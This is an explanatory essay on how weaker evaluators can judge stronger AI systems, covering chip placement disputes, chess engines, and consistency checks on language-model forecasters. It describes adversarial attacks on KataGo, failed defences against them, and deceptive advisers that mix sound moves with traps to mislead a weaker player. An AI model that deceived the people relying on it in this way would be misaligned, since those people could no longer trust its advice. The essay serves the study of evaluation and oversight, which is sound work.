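Evaluators can agree that a design is valid and still disagree about whether it is good. Researchers have argued for years over AlphaChip, Google's system for *macro placement*, deciding where to put the large blocks of a chip, such as its memory. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human engineers on all key measures. Google has since used AlphaChip in designing several generations of its tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip for running AI systems.

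AlphaChip places the blocks on a grid one at a time and then receives a score, the *proxy cost*, which combines the estimated wire length with how crowded the components and wires are. Reinforcement learning makes layouts with a low proxy cost more likely. To estimate the length of a wire, the program draws the smallest box around the points the wire must connect and adds the box's width and height. For points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 5), the box is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. The true length is known only after other software has placed the small components and routed every wire.

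Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, argues that the 2021 paper compared AlphaChip with weak versions of competing methods. One was *simulated annealing*, a method from the 1980s that repeatedly moves or swaps blocks, keeping most improvements and sometimes accepting a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. According to Markov, a better version of it beats AlphaChip in less time. Markov also objects that outsiders cannot repeat the main experiments because Google has not released the TPU designs it used. Patrick Madden, a specialist in chip placement, raised a similar concern in Communications of the ACM. He wrote that the field has public test designs so that people with secret methods can still compare results, and that Google's paper did not use them.

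Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, reply that the critics never tested AlphaChip properly. They mainly criticise a 2023 study from the University of California, San Diego. The study skipped *pre-training*, in which AlphaChip is first trained on other chip designs. On one processor, a version without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the result that a pre-trained version produced in six. The study also used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience, stopped training too early and tested AlphaChip on older chip technologies. Goldie and colleagues add that few modern designs are public, and that the San Diego team would not share some files needed to reproduce its results.

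The San Diego researchers then ran new experiments to answer these objections. The latest version of Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, passed peer review in 2025. It uses Google's pre-trained model, about ten times as many experience collectors as before, longer training and newer chip technologies. Their AlphaChip runs scored better than Google's published result on the one TPU-era test design that Google has released, which suggests that they ran AlphaChip correctly. Simulated annealing still scored better than AlphaChip on that design.

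These are their results for a processor called BlackParrot in an older, 45-nanometre technology. "Total lateness" adds up how late signals arrive across the chip. The last column counts each graphics processor as ten ordinary processors.

| Method | Length of wires (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
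| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce, an academic program | 26.9 | 4,485 | 868 | 0.31 |
| Cadence's commercial program | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 | 2.64 |
| Human experts | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 | not applicable |

AlphaChip beat simulated annealing on lateness here, as it did in six of the nine tests, but annealing produced shorter wires in seven of the nine. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of the six tests on large designs. Repeating a run could also change the outcome. In two AlphaChip runs on one design, with the same settings and on the same machine, one settled on a good layout and the other failed to learn.

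No one in this dispute claims that AlphaChip's layouts don't work. Markov accepts that both AlphaChip and simulated annealing produce valid layouts early on and then improve them. Cheng and colleagues found that the finished layouts passed the design-rule checks, except on one design, which had minor violations whichever method placed the blocks. CHIPS Alliance's *How Google is Applying Machine Learning to Macro Placement* reports that, in one comparison on a TPU, Google's method took 24 hours instead of six to eight weeks and shortened the wires by 3%, but left 23 more rule violations than the human layout. Engineers can find such violations automatically and fix them before manufacture.

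The disagreement is about what to compare AlphaChip with. As with Google's scheduling rule, beating a rival doesn't show how close its layouts are to the best possible, and the papers don't provide lower bounds that would give an optimality gap. Cheng and colleagues used a test that doesn't require knowing the optimal layout. They gave each method four copies of the same design to place together. A method could repeat its layout for one copy four times, so it should need at most four times as much wire. AlphaChip used 3.7% more than that, so it missed a better layout that it could have made by repetition. Simulated annealing did worse on this test, at 6.4%, though its wires were shorter overall. A method can pass the test with a poor layout if it wastes the same amount of wire on every copy.

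They also asked whether a lower proxy cost leads to a better chip. Their figures for 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design imply that, in a given pair, the layout with the lower proxy cost had shorter final wires about 70% of the time but a smaller worst delay only about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Goldie and colleagues had answered an earlier version of this criticism by saying that many useful training scores track the real goal only weakly. They also objected that the researchers had excluded high-cost layouts. This objection is fair, because comparing only good layouts tends to hide a relationship that would help weed out bad ones. But the proxy cost is still a poor guide for choosing among good layouts, so an evaluator should choose by the final measurements.

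The new experiments did settle one point in Google's favour, because AlphaChip performed no worse without an initial layout made by commercial software. Critics had suspected that this layout gave AlphaChip an unfair advantage, and the 2023 study had found that it shortened the wires by up to 10%.

Goldie and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from inside Google. In May 2020 engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced each one, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. Google then used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive TPU generations. Markov suggests that a company may use its own tools on unimportant blocks even when those tools are inferior. Goldie and colleagues answer that Google would not risk a multi-billion-dollar project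 to support a research paper, and that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts.

A blind ranking by the engineers who use the results is a good test, and growing use suggests that AlphaChip was useful to Google. But outsiders cannot examine the 20 blocks, and the software licences prevent Google from publishing the full comparison. The evidence from public designs, which anyone can check, favours the critics. *Nature* investigated the 2021 paper and in September 2024 added an addendum without retracting it. Markov has also alleged misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny.

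Both sides have had commercial interests. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. The team behind AlphaChip founded Ricursive, a company investors have valued at $4 billion, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026).

Later researchers have also tried to replace the proxy cost. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that the quality of a layout depends on many factors, including power delivery, and proposes learning the score from layouts by human experts. The learned score may capture factors that the proxy cost leaves out, but it may also mark down a good layout that no human would have drawn.

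### Circuits written by AI

Google also asked AlphaEvolve, the system that improved job placement in its data centres, to reduce the size and power use of a TPU arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. AlphaEvolve made a small change to the circuit's Verilog code that removed unnecessary bits. For example, the sum of two 8-bit numbers is at most 510, which fits in nine bits, so a tenth wire would always carry a 0 and engineers could safely remove it.

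AlphaEvolve builds only on correct programs, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). Google also required the circuit change to pass its own verification, and TPU designers, who could compare the new circuit with the old one, confirmed the result. Google's technical paper on AlphaEvolve reports that software used later in the design process had independently found the same saving, so the practical gain was smaller than it might appear.

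Engineers cannot check a new chip against an older version, and AI systems are now helping to design whole chips. Huxiu reports that OpenAI and Broadcom sent the Jalapeño chip design to the factory after about nine months, compared with the typical 18 to 24. Synopsys has announced seven specialised AI agents and plans to make them generally available by the end of 2026, according to Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. Cadence and Siemens also sell agents, but Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, observes that older tools still check the work of all these agents. This is reassuring for an evaluator because a design-rule checker applies the same rules whether a person or an AI drew the layout.

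The agents still fail often. The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that the best agent in a 2026 test, which used Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%. ChipAgents, a company that sells such agents, made the test difficult on purpose, so the score doesn't show how often agents fail at routine work.

If an agent writes both a new circuit and the tests for it, one misunderstanding can affect both. Suppose the specification says that an alarm should sound "after ten errors". The agent may build a circuit that waits for the eleventh error and write a test that checks for the same behavior. The simulation will pass, the gates will match the Verilog and the layout will meet every design rule. To catch the mistake, someone has to ask the customer which error should set off the alarm, then write a test for it without looking at the agent's circuit.

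## What can a weaker chess player judge about a stronger engine's moves?

A weaker player can tell from enough results that a chess engine is stronger, but can rarely tell whether a particular move is good. An engine is a program that chooses moves and estimates who is winning. Anyone who knows the rules can recognise a checkmate, so a beginner could referee a match between two engines that would each beat the world champion. But the result grades the whole game. Each side may make 40 moves, and the winner may have made several bad ones that the loser did not exploit.

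### Judging the player by results

Chess players summarise results as *Elo ratings*. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If two players have ratings *R<sub>A</sub>* and *R<sub>B</sub>*, the first player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R<sub>B</sub>* − *R<sub>A</sub>*)/400</sup>).

Players with equal ratings are each expected to score 50%, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score 91%. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores, so a surprising result changes it much more than a predictable win does.

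In 2017 Google DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) recount in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* that AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then the strongest engine, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. An evaluator who understands none of the moves can still calculate from these results that AlphaZero scored 64%, which corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points.

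Game results can also help grade a single move. The evaluator can compare two candidate moves by having copies of the same engine play 500 games from each and comparing the scores. But the scores depend on who plays the rest of the game. A sacrifice may win for an engine that finds the right follow-up and lose for the beginner who asked for advice. And if the engine misjudges a certain kind of position, both copies will make the same error, so the scores may not reveal it.

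### Endgame tablebases

With best play from both sides, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Nobody can calculate which for most positions, but an *endgame tablebase* lists the answer for every position with only a few pieces left. A program builds one by working backwards:

1. It marks every checkmate as lost for the player whose turn it is.
2. It marks a position as won if the player can move to a position that is lost for the opponent.
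3. It marks a position as lost if the player can move but every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

A beginner can use a tablebase to grade a grandmaster's moves. If a move turns a won position into a drawn one, it is a mistake, however clever it looks. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) grades human moves this way. The paper contrasts tablebases, which give perfect play in the positions they cover, with engines, which play strongly in all positions but mostly without guarantees.

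Tablebases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, while a game starts with 32. Engines can also look moves up in the same tables, so perfect play in the endgame is weak evidence of how well an engine plays in a crowded position. Tablebases also don't record how hard a position is to play. Miller and colleagues point out that a grandmaster would never lose some drawn positions but could easily go wrong in others.

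Researchers have also tested engines on positions that are outside the tables but have a proven answer. *Chess AI* (2021) gave Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, a puzzle with a forced checkmate. Leela missed it after examining 60 million positions. It had spent 92.5% of its search on a different first move, because the winning line includes a sacrifice that looks bad until the search reaches the checkmate. In *Impartial Games* (2022), Leela overlooked a checkmate in five moves during a game against Stockfish. It also struggled with *zugzwang*, a common endgame situation in which a player would be better off not having to move. These hand-picked cases involve old versions, so they don't give an error rate, but they show that an engine far stronger than any human can still be provably wrong. Engines can also contradict themselves, for example by rating a position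 and its mirror image differently. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests for such contradictions.

The claim that a move forces checkmate is one of the few that a weak player can verify alone. The engine has to supply a winning answer to every reply. In a checkmate in five, the defender replies four times. If there are two legal replies each time, the player has 16 lines to play through, but if there are 30, the player has 810,000. Most good moves don't force checkmate but lead to a slightly better position, which no short list of lines can prove.

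A weaker player could ask a language model to explain the move, but the explanation may be wrong. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) sorts the errors in such commentary. Some are about where the pieces stand, which a beginner can check by looking at the board. Others involve threats that don't exist, or claims that a move is forced when there are good alternatives. To catch that last kind of error, the player has to find one of the alternatives.

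### The program that beat KataGo and lost to amateurs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, is so strong that an evaluator would learn very little from an even match between it and a human. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, therefore played it three times with a two-stone advantage. Shin won 2–1, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). In the deciding game Shin had five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The win surprised the Go world because KataGo had overwhelmed other professionals who had the same advantage. But a player with a one-in-four chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about 16% of the time.

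Four years earlier, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) had found a much easier way to beat KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained a second program solely to beat it, with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to play well above human level, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched about 2,400 times as much before each move.

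The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo misevaluates large groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often did not fall until one move before it lost the group. An evaluator who relied on this estimate would also have been wrong.

KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Elo ratings place all players in a single order, so they must mispredict at least one of these four matchups.

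Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, and also won after giving it a nine-stone advantage. A professional with that advantage would normally beat any opponent, human or machine. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness. Millions of ordinary games could not reveal it because ordinary opponents have no reason to build such positions.

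### Attempts to repair KataGo

An earlier attacker had tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon. The researchers' first repair was a rule that stopped this in all 1,000 test games, but when they trained a new attacker against the protected version, it found the ring weakness.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. This worked against the original attacker, but after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the repaired program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The last column gives the results when the defended program used 65,536 steps of search per move. That is far more than the program needs to play at a superhuman level with either of the first two defences, and enough for it to play at top human level with the third.

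| Defence | Against the original attacker | Wins for an attacker trained against the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, including ones that Go players contributed | Defended well | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attackers and defending against them | Lost only a few percent of games | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | Lost 2.5% of games with less search | 78% |

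The second defence did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games when the defended engine searched little, but only 4% when the engine searched eight times as much. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute compared with finding the attack. But each defence worked only against the attacks it had encountered and failed against close variations, which humans find about equally easy to handle.

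An evaluator should therefore ask which attacker a defence has faced. In *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) cut the original attacker's success rate from 70% to 24% by mixing two types of network. All 720 test games were against that attacker, so the result doesn't show how the new network would do against one trained to beat it. Go programs may also be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Still, KataGo was vulnerable even though Go has fixed rules and few legal moves, and even though it had played an enormous number of games against itself, a strong opponent.

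### Honest and deceptive advisers

A player taking advice has to judge moves one at a time. Miller and colleagues proposed using chess to study this problem when the adviser may be hostile. Before each game, the player is randomly assigned an *oracle*, a far stronger program that can only send messages. The oracle is trained either to help the player win or to make the player lose. The player knows the odds of getting each kind but not which kind they have. The researchers would train the oracles together with an AI player, then let humans take the player's place.

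Suppose the player has a 50% chance of winning alone, 90% with honest advice and 10% with deceptive advice. If the player cannot judge the advice at all, following it improves the player's chances only when the adviser is more likely than not to be honest. In a bad position, the figures might be 10% alone, 40% with honest advice and 0% with deceptive advice. Following the advice then helps if the chance of honesty is above one in four, so it can be reasonable to follow an adviser who is probably deceptive. Miller and colleagues would discount such cases because they don't show whether the player can tell good advice from bad. They would also have the player choose a move before seeing the advice, to show whether the advice changed the player's choice.

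A deceptive oracle cannot recommend obviously terrible moves, because the player would stop listening. It has to mix good advice with moves that look good but fail later. It also cannot be too helpful, or the player may reach a position good enough to win without it.

The honest oracle has a problem too. The best move may look strange to a human, and a deceptive oracle can give any reassurance that an honest one can. To be believed, the honest oracle may have to recommend a weaker move that the player can understand. An evaluator who accepts only understandable advice gains some protection but gives up part of the benefit of having a stronger adviser. (Miller and colleagues also suggest letting the two oracles debate.)

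### The Deception Chess games

In 2023 a small group of volunteers tried a version of this with human advisers, though they played only two games. In each game, one player played against a computer while three stronger players advised them over a chat server. One adviser was honest, and the other two were trying to make the player lose.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, rated roughly 800–900 | Max, new to chess |
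| Advisers | Rated roughly 1,500–1,600 | Rated roughly 1,900 |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, perhaps 1,200–1,300 | Komodo 10, officially 1,400 but probably weaker |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |
| Guess about the advisers | Wrongly thought a liar was the honest one, with 70% confidence | Identified both liars |

By the Elo formula, a player rated 850 would expect to score about 9% against an opponent rated 1,250, and an adviser rated 1,550 about 85% against the same opponent. These ratings are guesses, but they suggest that Alex would probably have lost alone. According to *Deception Chess*, Alex recognised good moves among the suggestions that Alex would not have considered without them, and found judging moves much easier than finding them. This supports Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation, at least when the gap in skill is moderate.

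However, the win was partly due to luck. On move 21, the honest adviser recommended an attacking queen move. One of the liars made up a concern that the queen might get trapped, and Alex chose a quieter move. Engine analysis later showed that the concern was justified and that the liar had saved Alex from what could have been a losing blunder. The same liar had planned to build trust and betray Alex later, but the computer played so badly that the chance never came. On move 30, Alex rejected a sound sacrifice recommended by the honest adviser because it looked suspicious, which is the difficulty Miller and colleagues had predicted for an honest oracle.

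Max made the decisive mistake in the second game on move 22, capturing a rook on a liar's advice while running out of time. The honest adviser had insisted that it was a horrible blunder. White took Max's queen in reply and gave checkmate 12 moves later. Max had worked out who the liars were but still lost, and Alex won despite trusting one. Knowing whom to trust is therefore a different skill from knowing which move to play, and the choice of moves decided these games.

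Max was also confused by chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one the advisers suggested. One commenter objected that a beginner who keeps making such mistakes would lose even if every adviser were honest. Another replied that people supervising advanced AI will also misunderstand basic things, so a good test should cover whether honest advisers can notice and correct the confusion. Both points are reasonable, and a game with three honest advisers would have shown how much of the harm came from deception and how much from confusion.

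The advisers could discuss only a move or two ahead with Max. Beyond that, they had to appeal to general principles, which the liars could do just as convincingly. This suggests a larger gap in skill helps the deceiver. But the games also differed in the opponents, the advisers and the confusion over notation, so we cannot tell from them which difference decided the result.

### Learning from AlphaZero

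An evaluator can also become a better judge by learning from the engine. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues developed a method for extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero, including some that seem to go beyond what humans already knew. They gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrate these concepts, and all four became better at solving such positions.

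This is encouraging because the grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas that they had first missed. But the study had only four participants, all among the best players in the world, and a beginner may lack the background to understand the same positions. The study also shows that people can learn AlphaZero's ideas without showing that the ideas are right. KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups, for example, so someone who learned to judge them from KataGo would make the same mistake.

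Chess players can correct such mistakes because the rules settle who won, a game takes a few hours at most, and an engine can replay the same position thousands of times. But a city that asks an AI system where to build a hospital can build it only once, may wait ten years to see how well the site works, and may then find that doctors, patients and taxpayers disagree about whether it was a good choice.

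## What do contradictions between a system's answers reveal?

A contradiction between a system's answers shows that at least one is wrong, but usually not which. A city choosing a hospital site can't build on every site to compare the results, but it can ask an AI system several questions about each one. Suppose the system says that 80,000 people live within 20 minutes of a site and, in a separate session, that 70,000 people live within 30 minutes of it. Everyone within 20 minutes is also within 30, so the two figures can't both be right.

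Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr generalize this kind of check in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The evaluator needs a relation *P* between questions and a relation *Q* between answers, such that whenever the questions satisfy *P*, their true answers satisfy *Q*. For the hospital, *P* is that the second area contains the first, and *Q* is that the second population is at least as large. If the system's answers break *Q*, at least one of them is false, but they may all be false even if they satisfy *Q*.

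### Metamorphic testing

The idea comes from software testing. Testers usually compare a program's output with the right output, but for many programs nobody knows what that is. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed running the program again on a related input and comparing the two results. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a network of two-way roads. A tester who can't confirm that a route is the shortest can still run the program for the return trip, which must be equally long. The tester can also pick a stop along the route and check that the shortest distances to and from it add up to the total.

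If the program finds a route of 40 miles one way and 37 miles back, the tester knows the first answer is wrong, because a real 37-mile route proves that 40 miles isn't the shortest. Most contradictions don't show which answer is wrong.

Terragni (2026) reports in *From Untestable to Testable* that Meta, NASA and Google have all used metamorphic testing. One relation can generate millions of tests without an answer key. Terragni's group collected 191 relations for language tasks, including one that says paraphrasing a question should not change the answer. They used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on three language models, including GPT-4, and the models failed 18% on average. But when the researchers examined 937 of the failures by hand, only about 62% were real errors. In other cases, the paraphrase had changed the meaning, or two different answers were both acceptable. A contradiction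 proves an error only if *Q* follows from *P*, which is easier to guarantee for road distances than for ordinary language.

### Leela's contradictions

The rules of chess imply exact relations between the correct evaluations of different positions. Fluri and colleagues used four of these relations to test Leela Chess Zero. They set it to search 400 positions per evaluation, which is enough for it to play better than any human. Leela scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

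- **Forced move:** if a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change who is winning, so the score should stay the same.
- **Recommended move:** the score should also stay about the same after the move that Leela considers best.
- **Mirrored position:** if White and Black swap positions, their scores should swap too.
- **Transformed board:** without pawns or castling, direction doesn't matter, so rotating or reflecting the board should not change the score.

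The positions for the first three checks came from games between masters. For the last check, the researchers generated random positions without pawns. The table gives the share of positions in which two scores that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
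| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is still about 180, and some affected the choice of move. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move it gave Black no chance, because the move let White force checkmate. A beginner who compared the two numbers would have known something was wrong.

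Searching eight times as many positions reduced Leela's failures on the recommended-move check by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The researchers also wrote a program that looked for contradictions by repeatedly altering and combining the positions that produced the largest ones. It found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. Differences above 0.75 appeared in 0.09% of the 50,000 positions it tried, or about 45, compared with about five in a random sample. It found fewer small differences because it was looking for large ones. As with KataGo, the failure rate on ordinary positions is a poor guide to what a determined opponent could find.

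Engines that play about equally well can also differ in consistency. The researchers adjusted two versions of Stockfish until each played about as well as Leela. On mirrored positions, the version with a neural network contradicted itself by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of cases. The version with handwritten rules, which searched far more positions, did so in 1.4% of cases.

### Forecasts and bail decisions

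Fluri and colleagues then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions about the future, such as whether women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. GPT-3.5's totals were off by more than 20 percentage points on 53% of the pairs, and GPT-4's on 11%. GPT-4's advantage was much smaller on a harder check, *Bayes' rule*. Under this rule, the chance of *A* times the chance of *B* given *A* must equal the chance of *B* times the chance of *A* given *B*, because each product is the chance that *A* and *B* both happen. GPT-4 broke this rule badly in 59% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 69%.

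Consistency checks can also help on tasks where experts disagree about the right answer. Judges may differ on whether to grant a suspect bail, but they should agree that a worse criminal record is no reason to grant it. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 suspects, along with ten altered versions of each. For 78 suspects, or 5%, the decision moved in the wrong direction. Only ten of these were switches between yes and no, and the rest involved an answer of "undecided". In a separate test on human rights cases, the researchers reworded the fact that another model had weighted most heavily, and half of that model's findings of "no violation" flipped.

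### Measuring a contradiction in money

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. One way to measure this inconsistency is to treat each probability as the price at which the forecaster would buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if that outcome happens. A trader sells the forecaster both tickets for a total of £1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the trader pays £1.00 and keeps 20p whatever happens. If both forecasts were 40%, the trader would buy both tickets for 80p and collect £1.00.

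A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a profit. Bruno de Finetti proved that a trader can make one exactly when the probabilities cannot all belong to a single probability distribution. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) scores forecasts by the largest guaranteed profit per £1 ticket. Here, a 20p profit on two tickets gives a score of 0.10. The score also shows how far the forecasts are from being consistent, since moving each by 10 percentage points, to 50%, would remove the contradiction.

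The method also works on less obvious cases. One model in their study gave a 40.00% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.33% that it would fall in the next, and 81.67% that it would fall in either. The first two add up to only 78.33%. A trader who buys the first two tickets and sells the third makes about 3.3p on three tickets, for a score of 0.011.

### Do consistent forecasters turn out to be more accurate?

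An evaluator can calculate this profit today but can't measure the accuracy of a forecast about 2035 until 2035. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) examined whether the profit predicts accuracy. They tested forecasters built on eight language models, using questions whose answers became known only after the models were trained. They measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

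The table gives the correlation between inconsistency, measured by guaranteed profit, and the Brier score. A value of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship in which less consistent forecasters were less accurate, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The conditional check multiplies the chance of *A* by the chance of *B* given *A* and compares the result with the stated chance of both. The last row uses the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam instead.

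| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions based on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Exam error rate | 0.55 | 0.38 |

A second way of scoring the contradictions gave higher combined correlations, of 0.85 and 0.66. These correlations are useful for choosing between forecasters, but the exam results suggest that they exist partly because better models do better in general. The sample of forecasters was also small, and the simplest check, on an event and its opposite, gave a correlation in the wrong direction on the news questions. Nor can an evaluator use a correlation across forecasters to determine whether a particular forecast is right.

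### Newer models

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models in 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. They asked each model, in separate sessions, for the chances of 14 overlapping events, such as a stock's next-day return falling in a given range. Average consistency scores ranged from 0.002 to 0.199, so the least consistent model typically had at least one forecast that would need to move by 20 percentage points to make its answers consistent. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the rankings by accuracy and by consistency were very similar, with a correlation of 0.91. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy but not the validity of the consistency score. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model released in August 2025, was more consistent than all the newer models tested.

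Small changes to the question greatly affected how much GPT-OSS-120B contradicted itself. Adding a remark such as "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" could increase its guaranteed losses about tenfold, while asking about all 14 events in one request almost eliminated the contradictions. An evaluator should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, because a system that sees them together can give consistent answers that are still wrong.

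Simple checks can also make models look better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported that most models did very well on two measures, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for outcomes that imply each other.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives one reason why contradictions persist. Suppose half the authors in a model's training data assert a claim and half deny it, but 70% of the texts in one style assert it, compared with 30% in another. A model that predicts text perfectly will assign the claim a probability of 70% when asked in the first style and 30% when asked in the second. More data of the same kind would not remove the difference, because the model has correctly learned how often texts in each style assert the claim. But the style of a user's question is no evidence of whether the claim is true.

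### Errors that stay consistent

A system's answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. If a route planner's map lacks a new bridge, the planner will give the same wrong distance in both directions, and the distances to and from every stop will add up. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and whose forecasts never contradict each other. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything will pass several of the checks that Paleka and colleagues used.

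Asking more related questions can expose more contradictions, but never guarantees that the answers are right. Dragonevskiy notes that checking a large collection of logically connected probabilities for complete consistency is as hard as the hardest problems in NP. In practice, evaluators have to check small groups of probabilities.

Removing a contradiction usually corrects only a small part of the error. If a system gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and a 60% chance that it won't, changing both forecasts to 50% improves their average Brier score from 0.26 to 0.25, whether or not the event happens. If the event was almost certain, the new forecasts are consistent but still poor.

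In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several repairs on a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. Negative numbers in this table are improvements. The last column covers forecasts that should add up to 100%.

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reconciles the forecasts without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
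| A formula moves them to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Averaging ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| A model trained to reconcile them, using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

The first repair removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model did best on accuracy, but its improvement fell to 2.7% without the forecaster's reasoning. An evaluator who wants to use contradictions as a warning therefore needs to check the original forecasts, because good and bad forecasters both pass a consistency check after a perfect repair.

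### Agreement among repeated answers

A common way to check a language model is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. This works if the model's wrong answers vary and its right answers agree. But voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, the majority of 65 attempts will be right only about 5% of the time. If the percentages were reversed, the majority would be right about 95% of the time.

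Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested majority voting on 198 graduate-level science questions, taking 64 answers to each from two small, older models. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for the first model and from 27% to 31% for the second, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions. Even where agreement was highest, the most common answer was right only 53% of the time for the first model and 29% for the second. Larger models may do better, but an evaluator would need questions with known answers to measure how reliable their agreement is.

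Repeating a question can miss contradictions that reworded or related questions expose. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, it gave the same answer every time in 95% of cases, yet its answers to related questions still conflicted. In the 2023 forecasting tests, GPT-3.5's answers strongly conflicted on about 6% of questions repeated word for word and about 30% of reworded ones. Asking a different model may reveal more, though models can share errors.

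### Training a system to agree with itself

Developers can train models to avoid contradictions. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) argues for doing so, partly because a model whose explanations match its actions would be easier to audit. It acknowledges that such training can fail in the same ways as training on human approval, for instance if the model learns to exploit the scoring.

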